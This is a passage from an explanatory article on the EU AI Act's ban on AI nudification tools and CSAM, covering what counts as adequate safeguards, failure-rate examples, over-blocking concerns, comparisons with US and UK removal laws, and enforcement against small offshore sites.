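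A depiction counts as realistic if the person's face, voice or body is believable, even if the setting is absurd, so the law would cover a lifelike nude of a politician on the moon. But the law doesn't specify how closely a figure must resemble someone for that person to be "identifiable", and researchers also consider that question unsolved.

None of these exclusions applies to the CSAM ban, which takes its definition from a 2011 EU directive on child sexual abuse. The ban has a separate exception for people with a lawful reason to make such material, including some red teams.

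### When safeguards are adequate

Recital 12 suggests most of the safeguards described in earlier sections: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, restricting use, detecting abuse, and acting on reports. These are examples, so a provider can choose among them.

The provider's choice of safeguards is adequate if it matches the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent[s] or sufficiently reduce[s]" the likelihood of forbidden output. The provider must allow for foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards that don't require significant technical changes. The word "demonstrably" suggests that a provider needs evidence, so a company that has never measured its failure rate would be in a weak position.

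Providers also have to correct misuse that they observe or that people report. Their duties depend on the system and how they released it, since a developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

Two invented photo editors show how the test might work. Suppose a tester sends each one 1,000 requests to undress photographs of adult volunteers:

| | Editor A | Editor B |
|---|---|---|
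| Safeguards | A list of banned words | Refusal training, a joint check of the photograph and request, an output filter, and a limit on repeated attempts |
| Nude pictures produced | 350 (35%) | 5 (0.5%) |
| Response to reported misuse | None | Fixes the weakness and repeats the test |
| Likely result | Breaks the ban | Probably complies |

Editor A's failures are foreseeable and easy to reproduce, and far better safeguards are available. Adding more words to the list wouldn't solve the problem, because the editor never checks the finished picture. The law also requires the company to correct misuse as well as prevent it, and the company has no way to correct it.

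Editor B's case is less certain. Five failures in 1,000 tests are consistent with a true rate from about 0.2% to 1.2%. At the observed rate of 0.5%, and if attempts are independent, a user who makes 200 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one nude picture. If the service stops the user after five attempts, the chance is about 2.5%. The limit on attempts could therefore decide whether the outcome is "reproducible".

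Even with that limit, 10,000 such requests a day would produce about 50 nude pictures. If the photographs showed people who had not consented, each picture could harm someone. A regulator would have to decide whether a system that produces 50 a day "reliably" prevents such pictures.

### What the law leaves open

The regulation doesn't set an acceptable failure rate. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while recital 12 also accepts safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The recital sounds more lenient, but a court should give more weight to the article, because recitals help interpret the rules but are not rules themselves.

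The regulation also does not specify the denominator for the failure rate. A company would prefer to report failures as a share of all live requests, but a persistent tester's success rate is a better measure of the risk to someone targeted by a determined user.

"State of the art" is also unclear. It more naturally means the best methods available than common practice. If it meant common practice, the standard for small image apps would be very low, since only 3% of the popular ones AI Forensics checked on Hugging Face had an output filter. The safeguards also have to be reasonable for the specific system, so a small developer may not need every safeguard OpenAI has.

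Another open question is how much work counts as "significant technical modification". Deleting a filter may take one line of code, and installing an add-on that generates nudity may take a few clicks. Koever writes that someone who strips the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the modified version. That partly answers the concern that the original developers would be liable for everything strangers do with the model, but a regulator could still ask whether the developers made the safeguards too easy to remove.

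The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and is taking comments until January 8, 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The draft complements existing guidelines on the AI Act's other banned practices. Those existing guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. So even if the final guidelines gave an acceptable failure rate, a company that met it could still lose in court.

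### Is the standard too vague?

The main objection to a vague standard is that it encourages companies to block too much. A large company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is up to €1.4 billion. The ban has no penalty for refusing a lawful request. A company worried about a fine that large might well accept the stricter threshold in the earlier example, which blocked about 750 extra permitted requests for each miss it prevented.

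Excessive blocking could also make the exclusions meaningless. The ban doesn't cover a realistic nude of an invented adult, but a filter usually can't detect whether the person is real, so the easiest way to avoid a fine is to refuse all realistic nudity.

The legislators explained their reasons mainly in recitals 12 and 14. They accepted that the bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, but argued that narrow definitions keep the interference proportionate. They required only reasonable and adequate measures for general-purpose systems, and did not want to stop companies from developing the underlying technology. Under a flexible standard, the requirements can also differ between hosted services and downloadable models, and become stricter as safeguards improve.

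The European Parliament approved the wider package of AI Act changes in June by 423 votes to 57, Stanciuc reports. The package also postponed rules for high-risk AI systems, so the margin is weak evidence of support for this standard.

The case for flexibility over a fixed limit on failure rates is fairly strong, because the measured rate depends heavily on the choice of test. One recent model produced flagged pictures for about 4% of the pornographic requests in the I2P benchmark and 52% of those in RevGen. A company that had to stay below 5% could pass by choosing I2P.

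Regulators could still make the standard much clearer by setting a method of measurement. They could specify the kinds of requests, the number of attempts per user, and how to judge the pictures. They could also require companies to report wrongful blocks as well as misses, which would reveal excessive blocking.

### Preventing images or removing them

A duty to prevent images applies before anyone is harmed, while a duty to remove them usually begins after publication. For intimate images of adults, the EU, the US and the UK combine the two differently:

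| | EU | US Take It Down Act | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering a tool that makes them | Banned if it is intended for this or lacks adequate safeguards | No duty on image generators | Ministers announced a ban on nudification tools in December 2025 |
| Making one without consent | Banned for deployers, with private users left to national law | Not covered unless someone publishes it or threatens to | A crime in England and Wales, as is asking someone else to make one |
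| Removing one after publication | No fixed deadline | Within 48 hours of a valid request | Within 48 hours |

The Take It Down Act became US law in May 2025. It made publishing nonconsensual intimate images (NCII) a federal crime, whether the image is real or AI-generated, and gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Someone who makes a fake nude and keeps it private doesn't break this law, though a state law may forbid it.

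In England and Wales, the law can punish the person who makes the image even if nobody else sees it. This fills a gap that the EU ban seems to leave, but it relies on the police finding out about a private image. Requiring safeguards in the generator can protect a victim who never learns that anyone tried to make the image.

A 2024 EU directive requires member states to make publishing such images a crime by June 2027, but the EU still has no fixed deadline for removing them. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) criticises the lack of a deadline and contrasts it with the 48-hour rules in the US and UK. It also argues that the EU should measure success by how many images it prevents rather than how many it removes.

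Grok's output in January supports their second argument. The New York Times estimate works out at about 200,000 sexualised pictures of women a day. Even if all of them had qualified for removal, Grok would have posted another 400,000 before the 48-hour deadline for removing the first day's pictures. Each woman would also have had to find and report her picture.

Automatic detection can reduce that burden. Digital Watch's *UK regulator updates online safety guidance on AI-generated intimate imagery* reports that Ofcom plans to recommend that some platforms use hash matching to find illegal intimate images. This would mainly help victims whose pictures keep reappearing.

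Removal deadlines can also lead platforms to block too much. With 48 hours to decide whether a complaint is genuine, a platform may find it safest to delete a lawful picture.

### Can the ban reach small offshore services?

Nine of the ten most-visited websites for undressing people in photographs were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the EU's ban on AI nudifiers took effect. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that the sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main protection seemed to be a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent.

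Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Because the person was invented, these results did not fall under the ban, and a site could claim it would have blocked a picture of a real person. Testing with photographs of consenting real people would show whether that is true, and the article suggests a legal safe harbour for such tests.

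The ban's first morning is too early to judge enforcement, since no authority could have finished a case by then. The law's limit on fines is a more lasting weakness. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of €35 million and 7% of turnover. A site with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000. That may not deter a profitable business, especially one based where EU authorities would struggle to collect the money.

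The law is easier to enforce against large companies. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT, and systems built into very large platforms, such as Grok on X. For systems on those platforms, it starts from the platform's own risk reports, but none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. National authorities handle most other cases. Germany's authority has received more than 40 new staff positions for its AI Act work, according to Koever. Victims can also complain to the authorities or go to court themselves.

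The most promising way to reach small sites is through the larger companies they depend on. Mantzarlis found that the sites used services from Cloudflare and Google, and that the platform behind one of them advertised on Meta. Under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta on December 2 what they were doing to stop such apps from spreading through their app stores, search engine and social networks.

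Shultz and colleagues want similar duties for web hosts, payment providers and domain registrars. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. Only eight had a manipulated picture online at the time. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to an undressing tool beside a politician's biography or portrait. Such a page may contain no illegal picture to remove and no AI system to ban, so the researchers want the EU's rules to cover gateway sites.
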